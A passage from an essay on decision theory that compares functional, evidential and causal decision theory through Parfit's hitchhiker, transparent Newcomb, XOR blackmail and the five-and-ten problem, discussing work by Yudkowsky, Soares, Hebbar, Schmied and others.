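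If Kollin is right, the collapse claim becomes easier to defend. Once both theories identify the agent with her algorithm, an EDT agent conditions on F instead of on her physical act, so she smokes in the smoking lesion, as evidential FDT agents do. The choice between F and the act then no longer distinguishes FDT from EDT. Someone who says that FDT is EDT still has to deal with updatelessness and with the choice between intervening and conditioning.

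Near copies make that choice hard to avoid, because an agent that identifies with an algorithm controls only exact copies of that algorithm. Demski has described controlling the policy of agents who "sufficiently resemble" oneself. Kollin thinks this could simply be a commitment to evidentialism, regardless of what one believes an agent is.

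## Parfit's hitchhiker: choosing after the outcome is known

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit, the agent chooses after she learns the outcome, whereas in Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma she chooses before she learns whether the box is full or what her twin has done.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a ride into the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal but can tell with 99% accuracy whether someone is lying. If the driver leaves her to die, the agent loses the equivalent of $1,000,000. Once she is in the city, should she pay?

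An EDT agent conditions on being in the city, where paying costs her $1,000 and refusing costs nothing, so she refuses. A CDT agent also refuses, because paying would only cause her to lose the money. If they can foresee this in the desert, neither can honestly say that she will pay, so the driver almost always leaves them there.

An FDT agent asks what would happen if her algorithm returned "pay" or "refuse" on finding herself in the city:

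- "pay": 0.99 × −$1,000 + 0.01 × −$1,000,000 = −$10,990
- "refuse": 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × −$1,000,000 = −$990,000

So she pays, although she can see that she is already safe. With these payoffs, "pay" has the higher value once the driver's accuracy passes about 50.03%, which is only slightly better than chance.

### The same problem with glass boxes

Gary Drescher's transparent version of Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Both boxes are see-through, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 behind. EDT and CDT agents who see two full boxes take both, and an FDT agent takes only box B.

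MacDermott and colleagues put the expected winnings at $11,000 for an agent who would take both boxes. An agent who would leave the $1,000 when the million is there, and take it when it isn't, can expect $990,010. Each figure is $1,001,000 more than its counterpart in the hitchhiker problem, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's remark that the problems are "precisely equivalent".

Many people would nevertheless pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing is responsible, because readers vividly picture a death in the desert in one story and money left behind in the other. Cheating someone who has saved your life also seems wrong in a way that outwitting a predictor doesn't. Schwarz thinks it is rational to take both transparent boxes because doing so guarantees the agent $1,000 more, even though most people who do so leave with only $1,000. He objects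 to measuring the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by how well it pays.

Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for taking one box:

- **Precommitment.** EDT and CDT agents would both bind themselves in advance to take one box if they could. If it is rational to bind oneself, it should be rational to behave predictably as though one had.
- **Information.** An EDT agent would pay for a blindfold. If the predictor knew about the blindfold, the agent would be back in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, which is worth $990,000 to her instead of $11,000, so she would give up as much as $979,000 to avoid seeing the boxes. A rational agent shouldn't expect free information to make her worse off.
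- **Utility.** FDT agents nearly always find the box full, and the others nearly always find it empty. Yudkowsky and Soares rest most weight on this argument and say that it gives the other two their force.

These are arguments against letting the observation decide the matter, but they don't favour intervening over conditioning. To support the third, Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone in the debate would think it great news that a beloved daughter follows FDT. But judging a decision method by how welcome the news of it would be is evidential reasoning, applied to the whole method instead of to one act.

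### Which change makes the agent pay?

An evidential FDT agent also pays the driver. She conditions on her algorithm returning "pay" in the city, but not on being in the city. In the graph for this problem, arrows run from F to the driver's judgement, from the judgement to the ride, and from both F and the ride to the payoff. No arrow points into F, so conditioning on F gives the same −$10,990 and −$990,000 as intervening on it.

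An agent who intervenes on F but also conditions on being in the city values "pay" at −$1,000 and "refuse" at $0, so she refuses, as an EDT agent would. If she left out the observation that she is in the city, she would pay. In both calculations, intervening on F gives the same result as conditioning on it.

The observation can be thought of as selecting a sample. Suppose that 1,000 people who would pay and 1,000 who wouldn't all meet the driver, who takes 990 of the payers and 10 of the refusers to the city. Someone who surveys the 1,000 people in the city finds that the payers are $1,000 poorer and the refusers have lost nothing. Someone who surveys all 2,000 travellers finds that 10 payers and 990 refusers died. Both findings are frequencies and require no causal assumptions. An EDT agent in the city relies on the frequencies among those who reached it, and an evidential FDT agent relies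 on the frequencies among all the travellers.

MacDermott and colleagues reach the same conclusion using mechanised causal graphs. In these graphs, each ordinary variable has a parent called its mechanism, which fixes how that variable responds to its inputs. A decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule, or policy. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the rule influences the act directly and also influences the prediction, because the predictor studies the rule. The prediction in turn influences the act, because the agent sees the boxes before choosing.

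An EDT agent conditions on both her act and the prediction. With the prediction fixed, her act gives no further evidence about the million, so her options differ only by the $1,000. An FDT agent intervenes on the rule and doesn't condition on the prediction, so her calculation still includes the rule's effect on the money through the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that FDT reaches its verdict here because it doesn't condition on observations, rather than because of its special notion of logical causation.

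They support this by comparing six theories. Followers of EDT, CDT and a version of FDT that updates on observations take both boxes, while followers of the updateless versions of all three take one. Followers of updateless CDT take one box without any logical causation, as in the original Newcomb's problem. Followers of updating FDT also intervene on logical variables but take both boxes, so logical intervention isn't enough to produce FDT's answer.

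The formula for **updateless EDT** is E(V | rule = *d*), so the agent conditions on her whole rule, whereas an evidential FDT agent conditions on the rule's output for one input. In the hitchhiker problem, only the output for "in the city" affects the payoff, so the two agents agree.

### Why the act won't do

MacDermott and colleagues say that EDT needs two changes for an agent to act as she would have committed herself to act. She must evaluate her decision rule instead of her act, and she must stop conditioning on what she has observed. If she evaluates rules but still conditions on being in the city, she will refuse to pay, because a rule of refusing leaves her $1,000 better off. For this reason they prefer the name "updatelessness" to "policy selection".

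The opposite half-measure also fails, though this isn't visible in the original story. Suppose an agent conditions on her physical act but not on the fact that she is in the city. Only people who reach the city can pay, so "I pay" guarantees that she survived, and its value is −$1,000. "I don't pay" includes everyone who died in the desert, so its expected value is much lower. She therefore pays, which happens to be FDT's answer.

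But now imagine a driver who tosses a coin to decide whom to rescue and takes no notice of what they would do in the city. Suppose the agent starts out thinking that her algorithm is equally likely to return "pay" or "refuse". The values are then:

| What she conditions on | Pay | Refuse, or not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Her act, ignoring the observation | −$1,000 | about −$667,000 |
| F, ignoring the observation | −$500,500 | −$500,000 |

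If the agent conditions on her act, she pays $1,000 to someone whose decision had nothing to do with her, whereas she keeps the money if she conditions on F. So replacing F with the act can lose her money even when she ignores her observation.

Letting the prediction depend on the act also causes a problem. Some versions of the transparent Newcomb problem have a predictor who fills box B if and only if she expects one-boxing. An agent who takes one box only when box B is empty would prove her wrong every time, so she can't be an accurate predictor of that agent. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the predictor forecast how the agent would respond to seeing the million in box B, so that her forecast depends on the agent's rule. The driver in the desert makes the same kind of forecast, and she can be right about a traveller who never reaches the city and so never chooses whether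 to pay.

### Forgetting what lies downstream

If updatelessness explains the verdict, FDT may look like a theory of intervention with an unrelated principle attached. *Operationalizing FDT*, a LessWrong post by Vivek Hebbar (2026), suggests that the principle could be part of what intervening means. In 2023, Hebbar had asked whether EDT, "logical EDT" and "logical CDT" were all the same theory, in a question listed on LessWrong's *Decision theory* page. In the 2026 post, Hebbar asks how to define the do-operator on a graph of logical facts.

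There are two ways to define an intervention on an act in an ordinary causal graph. One can cut the arrows into the act and then condition on the act, or one can also forget the values of everything downstream of the act before conditioning. The two definitions always give the same result in ordinary CDT, because everything downstream of an act is in the future and the agent hasn't observed it yet.

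On a logical graph, cutting the arrows into a decision can lead to a different choice from cutting them and also forgetting what lies downstream. In Parfit's hitchhiker, "I am in the city" lies downstream of "my algorithm pays", and the agent has already observed it. If she only cuts the arrows, she still knows she is in the city when she considers refusing, so she refuses. If she also forgets what lies downstream, she considers refusing without assuming that anyone rescued her, so she pays. An FDT agent whose do-operator includes forgetting therefore needs no separate rule about ignoring observations.

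Hebbar then points out that an agent could forget downstream facts *without* cutting the arrows into F. That gives four possible rules, shown here with what each recommends in the city:

| | Remembers facts downstream of F | Forgets facts downstream of F |
|---|---|---|
| **Cuts the arrows into F** | refuses | pays |
| **Leaves the arrows into F** | refuses (EDT) | pays (evidential rule with forgetting) |

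Hebbar calls the rule in the bottom right of the table an EDT variant with "logicausal un-updating", and it is closely related to evidential FDT. Hebbar's point lets a defender of FDT argue that updatelessness follows from a natural definition of intervention on a logical graph. But an evidentialist can adopt forgetting too, and in this problem the choice between the rows still makes no difference.

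The evidential rule with forgetting does need something that EDT doesn't, however. To know what to forget, the agent must know what is downstream of her algorithm's output. Being in the city is downstream, but rain there isn't, and probabilities alone don't obviously tell her which is which. So she needs at least part of the dependency graph, even though she conditions. An agent who follows the evidential FDT formula can avoid this, since she leaves out all her observations. (How one might define the direction of logical dependence is a question for the five-and-ten problem.)

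Forgetting downstream facts is also narrower than updatelessness. In counterfactual mugging, the coin toss isn't downstream of F, so an agent who forgot only downstream facts would remember that the coin had landed heads and refuse to pay the $100.

Hebbar's full proposal avoids this by adding a rule never to update on observations. The rule is there for a separate reason. An agent whose choice also determines what her copies do can count those copies twice, as she might in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't tell the awakenings apart. Each time she wakes, she can bet that the coin landed tails, winning $1 if it did and losing *x* dollars if it didn't.

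- Suppose she reasons that tails produces twice as many awakenings and so has a probability of 2/3. If she also counts the bet as made on both tails awakenings, its expected value is 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × *x*, so she accepts any *x* up to $4.
- Over many repetitions, half the tosses land tails and pay her $2, and the other half cost her *x*. She loses money on average whenever *x* is above $2.

Hebbar thinks this affects FDT as well as EDT, because under both theories an agent credits her decision with what many copies do. The proposed remedy is the same for both. If that is right, an evidentialist has a reason to be updateless that doesn't depend on FDT.

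Even with the extra rule, Hebbar's agent refuses to pay in a version of counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether a distant digit of π is even. To pay, she would also have to commit to ignoring what she has worked out, not just what she has seen. Hebbar says the same is true of EDT and CDT agents, so this case doesn't distinguish FDT from either theory. But it does show that the forgetting operator can't fully replace updatelessness.

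Hebbar is unsure whether to cut the arrows into F. The two forgetting rules give different answers in a logical version of XOR blackmail, a puzzle about a letter that depends on the reply. Hebbar also expects the rule that leaves the arrows in place to be more favourable to "evidential cooperation in large worlds", in which an agent cooperates with distant strangers because her choice is evidence about theirs. This resembles the cooperation between Kollin's near copies.

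### Reading FDT as a theory of commitment

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied separates updatelessness from decision theory altogether. He imagines an agent making a "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to, from now on. If she makes this commitment before she enters the desert, the driver sees that she will pay and rescues her. At the cash machine she wishes she could keep the $1,000 and may think paying is irrational, but she pays because she has become someone who keeps such commitments.

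On this reading, decision theory is about which choices are rational, and commitment theory is about how an agent should bind her future self to choices that aren't rational. Schmied says commitment theory gives the same practical recommendations as FDT, provided both use the same counterfactuals. He places the choice of counterfactuals, on which EDT and CDT disagree, in the "decision theory dimension" and the choice of whether to be updateless in the "commitment theory dimension". He thinks combining commitment theory with EDT "just works".

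When Yudkowsky and Soares compare FDT with EDT, they compare a theory that includes commitment with one that doesn't, and Schmied quotes a critic who finds it odd to treat the two as rivals. A fairer comparison would let the EDT agent commit herself in the desert. She would do so, because committing to pay is worth −$10,990 and remaining a refuser is worth −$990,000. Both agents then pay, and any remaining disagreement between FDT and EDT must come from whether the agent intervenes or conditions.

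The match is less exact if the agent hasn't committed herself in time. Suppose she first hears of the great commitment at the cash machine. Under EDT, she has good reason to make it for future cases but no reason to apply it to this one, since that would cost her $1,000. Under FDT, she should pay anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same complaint about CDT, whose followers would change how they decide in future problems but not in problems already under way. They report that some causal decision theorists accept this and hold that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time.

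Schmied thinks the gap hardly matters for people, because nobody has predicted people's earlier selves well enough for it to make a difference. Hebbar wants a decision theory to give the right answer for the right reason, and leaves open whether paying the driver is right in itself or only because of a commitment.

A harder case, which Schmied adapts from one of MacAskill's objections to FDT, shows a drawback of each view. The last person in the universe must take one of two transparent boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right will cover her living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. She can see a live bomb in Left, which will burn her to death if she takes Left. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there if and only if he predicted that she would take Right on seeing it. He makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases.

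An FDT agent takes Left, as long as she considers burning to death less than about a trillion trillion times as bad as the cleaning, because judged from before the prediction, a policy of taking Left almost guarantees that there will be no bomb and no mess. An evidential FDT agent also takes Left, because she conditions on F but not on the bomb. An EDT agent who hasn't committed herself takes Right. Schmied reports that Schwarz calls FDT's recommendation "insane". The objection is to ignoring what one can plainly see, so an evidentialist who becomes updateless to avoid dying in the desert has to answer it too.

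Schmied offers the commitment reading as a way for sceptics to accept FDT's recommendations without its stranger claims, though it isn't the view he prefers. A commenter compared it to the idea in ethics that the best rule may sometimes require an act that isn't the best available. Schmied replied that FDT's proponents make the much stranger claim that the seemingly irrational act is itself correct, and that he thinks they are right. So an EDT agent who has made the great commitment and an FDT agent can both pay the driver and still disagree about whether paying is rational once they are in the city.

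## XOR blackmail: a letter that depends on the reply

An agent who ignores what she has seen hands over $1,000 in Parfit's hitchhiker but keeps it in XOR blackmail. FDT's proponents use this problem more than any other to separate their theory from EDT. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares prefer it to the smoking lesion because the agent needn't be unsure of her own desires and the tickle defence doesn't help her.

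Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, described an early version called "Evidential Blackmail". An artificial agent that trades on the stock market sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and an honest researcher who can read its source code sends it a message. Yudkowsky and Soares moved the story to a house. The owner has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor, greedy but famously honest, finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a certain letter. He sends it if and only if exactly one of these holds:

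- the house has no termites, and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter;
- the house has termites, and she will refuse.

The sender explains this rule in the letter. ("XOR" means "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.) The owner receives the letter and must decide whether to pay.

In the LessWrong entry *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the name "XOR blackmail" because this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. The predictor didn't put the termites there and doesn't threaten to do anything.

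### Before and after the letter

Suppose the chance of termites is 10% and the predictor is never wrong. An EDT agent who receives the letter pays the $1,000. She reasons that if she pays, the house must be sound, so she loses only that amount, but if she refuses, it must have termites, and she loses $1,000,000.

The comparison looks different before any letter arrives:

| | Termites (10%) | No termites (90%) |
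|---|---|---|
| Owner who would pay | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | letter, loses $1,000 |
| Owner who would refuse | letter, loses $1,000,000 | no letter, loses nothing |

- would pay: 0.1 × −$1,000,000 + 0.9 × −$1,000 = −$100,900
- would refuse: 0.1 × −$1,000,000 + 0.9 × $0 = −$100,000

A policy of paying costs $900 on average and doesn't save any houses, because it only changes which houses get the letter. Yudkowsky points out in *termite dilemma* that the predictor can look for houses without termites and collect $1,000 from every EDT agent who owns one. An agent who refuses to pay gets the letter only if her house has termites, so for her it is a free warning.

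The predictor could ask for much more than $900, because an EDT agent who has received the letter would pay any amount below $1,000,000. If the predictor asked for $900,000, her policy of paying would cost her $910,000 on average, while agents who refuse would still lose $100,000 on average.

CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, but Yudkowsky and Soares show that they differ on what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose each has received the letter and therefore has termites. The CDT agent thinks that if she had paid, she would still have received the letter and would be another $1,000 poorer. The FDT agent thinks that if she were someone who pays, the predictor would not have sent her the letter.

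Levinstein and Soares present the FDT agent's reasoning as a dominance argument, in which refusing is better whether or not there are termites. They say she loses $1,001,000 if she has termites and pays. But that is the figure a CDT agent would calculate, because CDT holds the letter's arrival fixed. Under FDT, an owner with termites whose algorithm returns "pay" never gets the letter, so she loses $1,000,000, the same as if she refused. The argument still holds in a weaker form, since refusing is never worse and is $1,000 better if there are no termites.

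### Why the letter misleads

The letter is a common effect of the termites and the owner's reply. In the journal version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the graph for a CDT agent has arrows into the predictor's decision from both the infestation and the agent's predisposition. For an FDT agent, her algorithm's output, F, takes the place of the predisposition:

F → letter ← termites

Nothing else connects F with the termites, so they are independent until someone looks at the letter. Termites are in 10% of payers' houses and 10% of refusers' houses.

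A staircase light with a switch at each end works the same way. Suppose the light is on when exactly one switch is up. Normally, you can't infer the position of the upstairs switch from that of the downstairs switch. But if you see that the light is on and learn that the downstairs switch is up, you can infer that the upstairs switch is down. Flipping the downstairs switch would still turn off the light without moving the upstairs switch.

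Suppose 1,000 owners would pay and 1,000 would refuse, and 100 in each group have termites. The predictor writes to the 900 payers without termites and the 100 refusers with them. Among the owners who get letters, every refuser has termites and no payer does. Among all 2,000 owners, refusers and payers are equally likely to have termites. The correlation appears only because of how the predictor chooses who gets a letter, whereas in the smoking lesion a common cause produces a correlation across the whole population.

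Self-knowledge therefore doesn't help an EDT agent here. She has no urge that would explain away the correlation if she noticed it, and Yudkowsky and Soares say she pays even if she knows herself perfectly. They say ratification doesn't help either, because she still wants to pay once she knows she will.

Their claim about ratification holds if the predictor foresees what she finally does, including any last-minute change of mind. But suppose he foresees only her decision. If she has the letter and has decided to pay, her house must be sound, and she would save $1,000 by changing her mind, so paying fails the test. If she has decided to refuse, she must have termites, and changing her mind would cost her another $1,000, so refusing passes. An evidentialist who accepts ratification can therefore refuse some letters of this kind, but not the one in the original problem.

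### Four ways to handle the letter

Whether an agent pays depends on how and when she updates on the letter. Suppose the owner initially thinks there is a 10% chance she has termites and is 90% sure that her algorithm returns "refuse". She could receive the letter because she has termites and would refuse (0.1 × 0.9 = 9%), or because she has no termites and would pay (0.9 × 0.1 = 9%). These are equally likely, so the letter raises her probability of termites from 10% to 50%.

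| Method | F is "pay" | F is "refuse" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the letter, then condition or intervene on F | −$100,900 | −$100,000 | refuses |
| Update on the letter, then intervene on F | −$500,500 | −$500,000 | refuses |
| Condition on both the letter and F | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | pays |
| Intervene on F, then update on the letter | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | pays |

FDT and evidential FDT agents both use the method in the top row, and they get the same values because no arrow points into F.

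An agent who updates first and then intervenes keeps her probability of termites at 50% whichever output she supposes. Paying can only cost her money, so she refuses. An agent who intervenes first supposes that F is "pay", works out when the predictor would send the letter to someone who pays, and then updates on having received it. She concludes that her house is sound, just as she would by conditioning.

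The order of intervening and updating matters because the letter is downstream of F. Replacing A with F in the CDT formula would give an updating version of FDT, E(V | do(F = *a*), O = *x*). On the usual reading of Pearl's notation, this means intervening first and then updating inside the altered model, so an agent who followed the formula would pay despite intervening on her algorithm's output. The published FDT formula avoids this problem because it has no term for the observation.

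### Which step fails?

Levinstein and Soares conclude from this problem that FDT is "a genuinely new theory", since its verdicts differ from those of both CDT and EDT. The problem does show that FDT and plain EDT sometimes recommend different acts. But evidential FDT also differs from both CDT and EDT. Its followers refuse to pay here, unlike EDT agents, and take one box in Newcomb's problem, unlike CDT agents. So XOR blackmail is not a counterexample to the step from intervening on F to conditioning on F.

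The step from evidential FDT to EDT fails. It involves two changes, and either one is enough to make the agent pay. She pays if she conditions on F and the letter. She also pays if she leaves out the letter but conditions on her physical act, because the act is still evidence about the letter. Only people who receive the letter can pay, and those who pay have sound houses, so "I pay" is worth −$1,000. With the same 90% prior, "I don't pay" is worth about −$109,900, because it includes everyone with termites.

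FDT's defenders can still point out that an agent who intervenes can refuse to pay either by ignoring the letter or by updating on it before she intervenes. An agent who conditions has to ignore the letter to refuse, so she would pay if she ever learned something like its contents in a way she couldn't ignore.

### The case for paying

Soares discusses the problem with an anonymous correspondent in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017). The correspondent agrees that never paying is the best strategy at the start, but thinks paying is best once the letter has arrived. If the predictor is never wrong and the owner pays, she must be in the world without termites, since having termites would be a contradiction.

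Isaacs and Levinstein give a general rationale for this in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024), although they oppose EDT. Someone who wants to know how well off she would be if she performed an act needs to consider only the worlds in which she performs it. The probability of termites in those worlds is their probability given the act. An evidentialist can add that every owner who gets the letter and pays ends up $999,000 better off than every owner who gets it and refuses.

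Soares replies that paying the predictor wastes $1,000. Because the predictor is accurate, the owner gets the letter either exactly when she has termites or exactly when she doesn't. Her choice determines which, but it doesn't affect whether she has termites. Soares also suggests that she shouldn't assume her situation is real. To decide whether to send the letter when the house has no termites, the predictor has to imagine her reading it in that case. If she would refuse to pay, it is contradictory for her to get the letter in a house without termites, so he can't bring that situation about.

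This reply will mainly persuade people who already think that the owner shouldn't update on the letter. An evidentialist who is sure that she is real, and not just imagined by the predictor, can accept everything Soares says about policies and still pay. But she can't defend paying just by saying that she cares about her own future and not about hypothetical versions of herself, because a CDT agent has the same concern and refuses. She also needs the view that an agent should choose by conditional probabilities given all her evidence.

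A drawback of that view is that, before any letter arrives, an EDT agent who expects to follow EDT later would pay up to $900 to have her post destroyed unread. The predictor can also repeat the trick with every new rumour she hears.

The correspondent suspects that problems with perfect predictors contradict themselves. Soares says this one also works with 99% accuracy, and probably even with 51% if termites cost enough compared with the payment. An EDT agent does pay at both accuracies. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, whether the owner pays or refuses, then the chance of termites given the letter is about 0.1% if she pays and 91.7% if she refuses. An EDT agent therefore values paying at about −$2,100 and refusing at about −$916,700. At 51% accuracy, the values are about −$97,500 and −$103,700. A policy of paying is still worse than a policy of refusing at every level of accuracy.

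### Paying to make a warning less informative

The philosopher David Lewis accused evidentialists of managing the news, meaning that they choose acts because the acts would be good news and not because they improve anything. Isaacs and Levinstein think XOR blackmail supports the accusation, but in the journal Philosophers' Imprint they offer a case they consider stronger because it needs no exotic predictor.

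In their case, "Torture", kidnappers toss a fair coin. They will release John if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, they show him a coloured light in each of two rounds. Each light is either red or green, with a 90% chance of red if the coin landed tails and a 10% chance if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the device so that any later light will be red. The kidnappers then erase his memory of the round. He knows that he always makes the same choice on seeing red, and he now sees a red light.

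If John doesn't pay, his probability of torture is 90%. If he pays, he might be in the second round, seeing a red light he rigged himself. He might also have seen a green light earlier, which would cancel the evidence from the red one and leave the odds even. The red light is therefore weaker evidence of tails if he pays, so under EDT he should pay if he minds torture enough. But people who pay are tortured exactly as often as people who don't. They just see more red lights, so each one is weaker evidence. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a migraine-prediction company to send extra false alarms.

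The calculation depends on how John should reason when he doesn't know which round it is. Some philosophers hold that seeing red now should count only as learning that he sees red at least once. On that view his probability of torture is 0.495 / 0.59, or about 84%, whether or not he pays, so an EDT agent keeps his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein get around this by adding a second coin, which decides whether the first light is bright and the second dim or the other way round. John can then never have the same experience twice. Suppose he sees a dim red light:

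- if he pays on red: 0.4725 / 0.545, or about an 86.7% chance of torture
- if he doesn't: 0.45 / 0.5, or a 90% chance

If avoiding torture is worth $1,000,000 to him, the difference looks worth about $33,000, for a payment of $1 or $2.

Isaacs and Levinstein distinguish John's case from those in which an EDT agent pays to avoid information because she expects it to lead her into a bad choice later. Destroying the post unread is one such case. John has no later choice that depends on what he learns about the coin, so his money buys him only better news. The tickle defence doesn't help him. Isaacs and Levinstein grant that a ratification requirement plausibly would, but they distrust such requirements, partly because they sometimes rule out every option.

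They report that CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay. An evidential FDT agent also refuses. She conditions on her algorithm returning "pay" when she sees red, but not on having seen red. The coin lands tails half the time whatever her algorithm returns, and paying costs her $1.09 on average, counting both rounds. If she also updated on the red light, she would pay, because the light is a common effect of the coin and F, just as the letter is a common effect of the termites and F.

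Isaacs and Levinstein's case therefore doesn't count against evidential FDT, but their diagnosis might. They trace EDT's mistake to letting the probability of things upstream of the act vary with the act. Evidential FDT agents do something similar with F, which happens to be harmless in "Torture" because nothing upstream of F is connected with the coin. With Kollin's near copies, F does carry information about things upstream of it, but using that information leads to cooperation. To show that evidential FDT manages the news, a critic would need a case where using such information seems foolish.

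### When the letter is a theorem

Hebbar proposes a candidate in *Operationalizing FDT*. Early in life, before hearing of updatelessness, an agent finds a proof that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. She must decide whether to burn the money, given that burning it is not logically upstream of her death.

If she conditions on F given the proof, "burn" means she lives and "keep" means she dies, so she burns the money. If she intervenes on F, her chance of dying is the same either way, so she keeps the $10. Hebbar reports the same difference between the two rules that tell an agent to forget whatever is downstream of F. She burns the money if she leaves the arrows into F in place and keeps it if she cuts them. Unlike the termite letter, this would be a counterexample to the step from intervening on F to conditioning on F.

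Whether it succeeds depends on how the theorem fits into the graph. The termite letter is downstream of F, so an agent who follows either forgetting rule forgets it and refuses. The theorem is arguably downstream of F too, since "exactly one of these will happen" is true partly because of what her algorithm returns. If so, the agent would also forget the theorem and keep her $10 without cutting any arrows. Hebbar's verdict seems to require that she treat the theorem as knowledge of how two facts are related, and keep this knowledge when she forgets the facts. The post raises but doesn't fully answer the question of how an agent could forget one without the other. If the relation comes from some mathematical fact upstream of both F and her death, the problem has the same structure as Kollin's near copies, with a far less attractive verdict for the evidential agent.

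Updateless EDT doesn't obviously help, because a theorem the agent has proved is not an observation. One of several ways out that Hebbar considers is to deny that the situation can arise. In the termite problem, the owner believes the strange claim because an honest predictor sent it to her. But Hebbar's agents never update on observations, and without such updates it is hard to see how an agent could prove the link unless burning the money really did affect the agent's death. Hebbar also mentions the reply that our judgement of the right choice shouldn't depend on whether a conceivable scenario turns out to be impossible.

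An evidentialist could instead ignore the proof and choose as she would have wanted to before she found it. Suppose that, before finding it, she gave herself a 10% chance of dying soon, whatever her algorithm returned, and expected to find a proof of this kind whenever there was one. A policy of burning the money would cost her $10 in the 90% of cases where she lives and would never save her life, so she would choose to keep it. This works only if she saw no earlier connection between her output and her death. If she already suspected that both came from the same mathematical source, conditioning would favour burning the money even before she found the proof.

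So if the case is possible, an updateless evidentialist can keep her $10 only by ignoring mathematics that she knows. An FDT agent who intervenes doesn't have to ignore it, but she does have to imagine keeping the money and surviving, which her own proof rules out. In the MIRI correspondence, Soares denies that this kind of imagining is a flaw, since any deterministic agent has to imagine acts she won't take. But the FDT agent's decision looks worse here than it did with the letter. An owner who gets the letter and refuses to pay can point to all the refusers with sound houses who never got one. An agent who keeps her $10 after proving the theorem will die soon, and she can appeal only to what she would have chosen when she knew less. Hebbar lists burning the money for evidential reasons as one of the available answers.

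An agent who ignores mathematics must also decide how much of it to ignore, since she needs some to compare her options. Hebbar provisionally suggests that she update "some amount" on logical arguments but never on observations. This requires a distinction between arguments she evaluates internally and results she gets from an external calculator, which Hebbar calls "arbitrary and ugly". An evidential agent who followed the rule would ignore the theorem if she read it off a screen, but might burn her $10 if she had proved it herself.

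## The five-and-ten problem: supposing a false statement about one's own output

An agent can choose badly because of what she proves about her own choice, even when the right choice is obvious. Suppose she may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill from a table. She wants as much money as possible, and nobody has predicted what she will do. She is a computer program that can read its own source code, and she compares her options by looking for proofs about them. In what MIRI researchers call the five-and-ten problem, an agent like this proves that if she takes the $10 bill, she gets nothing, so she takes the $5.

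The problem matters for the collapse claim because an evidential FDT agent supposes, for each option in turn, that her algorithm returns it. The algorithm returns only one option, so all her other suppositions are false. She may not need the do-operator if she can condition on a false mathematical statement and get sensible answers. Otherwise, no one can follow evidential FDT yet.

### A proof that the $10 is worthless

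The agent searches for a proof of this statement, labelled P:

- If she takes the $5, she gets $5, and if she takes the $10, she gets $0.

If she finds a proof, she takes the $5. Otherwise she takes the $10. This design looks cautious, since she passes up the larger bill only after proving that taking it would leave her worse off.

She can find such a proof because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that if we can prove in ordinary arithmetic the statement "if P is provable, then P is true", we can also prove P.

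The argument then goes like this:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
2. The agent will find it, so she will take the $5.
3. The $5 bill is worth $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. She doesn't take the $10. In logic, an "if" statement whose first part is false counts as true whatever the second part is, so "if she takes the $10, she gets $0" is vacuously true.
5. So if P is provable, P is true.
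6. The agent knows her own source code, so she can prove step 5 herself. By Löb's theorem, she can therefore prove P.

She finds the proof, which contains no mistakes, and takes the $5. The second half of P is true only because she doesn't take the $10, and she doesn't take it because she has proved P.

The steps above assume that she can search forever, but a search with a long enough time limit leads to the same result. An agent designed slightly differently, to act on the first proof she found, might avoid that result. "If she takes the $10, she gets $10" is also provable, so which bill she took would depend on the order of her search.

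A more reliable repair is the "chicken rule", under which the agent takes any option as soon as she proves that she won't take it. Since the $10 bill is worth $10, P implies that she won't take it. A proof of P would therefore make her take it, which would make P false. If her system proves only truths, no such proof exists. The rule blocks this argument but not Troll Bridge, a harder problem that, according to *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, relies on the agent "respecting logic" in a particular sense.

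*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* describes the same problem in terms of probabilities. An agent in a deterministic universe knows her own source code, and her model gives a 100% chance that she takes the $5. Conditioning on taking the $10 then gives her "complete garbage". Depending on how she handles this, she may always take the $5, which makes her model accurate. Spohn's objection to EDT had the same form, except that his agent's certainty was an arbitrary starting belief, whereas this agent gets hers from logic and so can't dismiss it as unreasonable. A reasoner who knew all of logic would give probability zero to every false statement about her own output.

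A CDT agent takes the $10, because she can work out what would follow from an act she is certain not to perform. But to do this, she imagines a breach of physical law. Suppose a demon would destroy the universe if it ever found such a breach. It never will, so it should make no difference to anyone's choice. But if the CDT agent is 99% sure that the past and the laws of physics determine that she takes the $5, and she holds both fixed while she imagines taking the $10, she calculates a 99% chance that taking it would end the universe. So she takes the $5, as she expected to. An FDT agent imagines changing her algorithm's output instead of her act, so her body can obey the laws of physics, but she has to imagine a breach of mathematics.

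### Supposing the impossible

*Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* uses a robot to introduce the difficulty. The robot learns its own source code, "A". It believes it can take either action X or action Y, and it takes X. Later it simulates A on the same observations and finds that A returns X.

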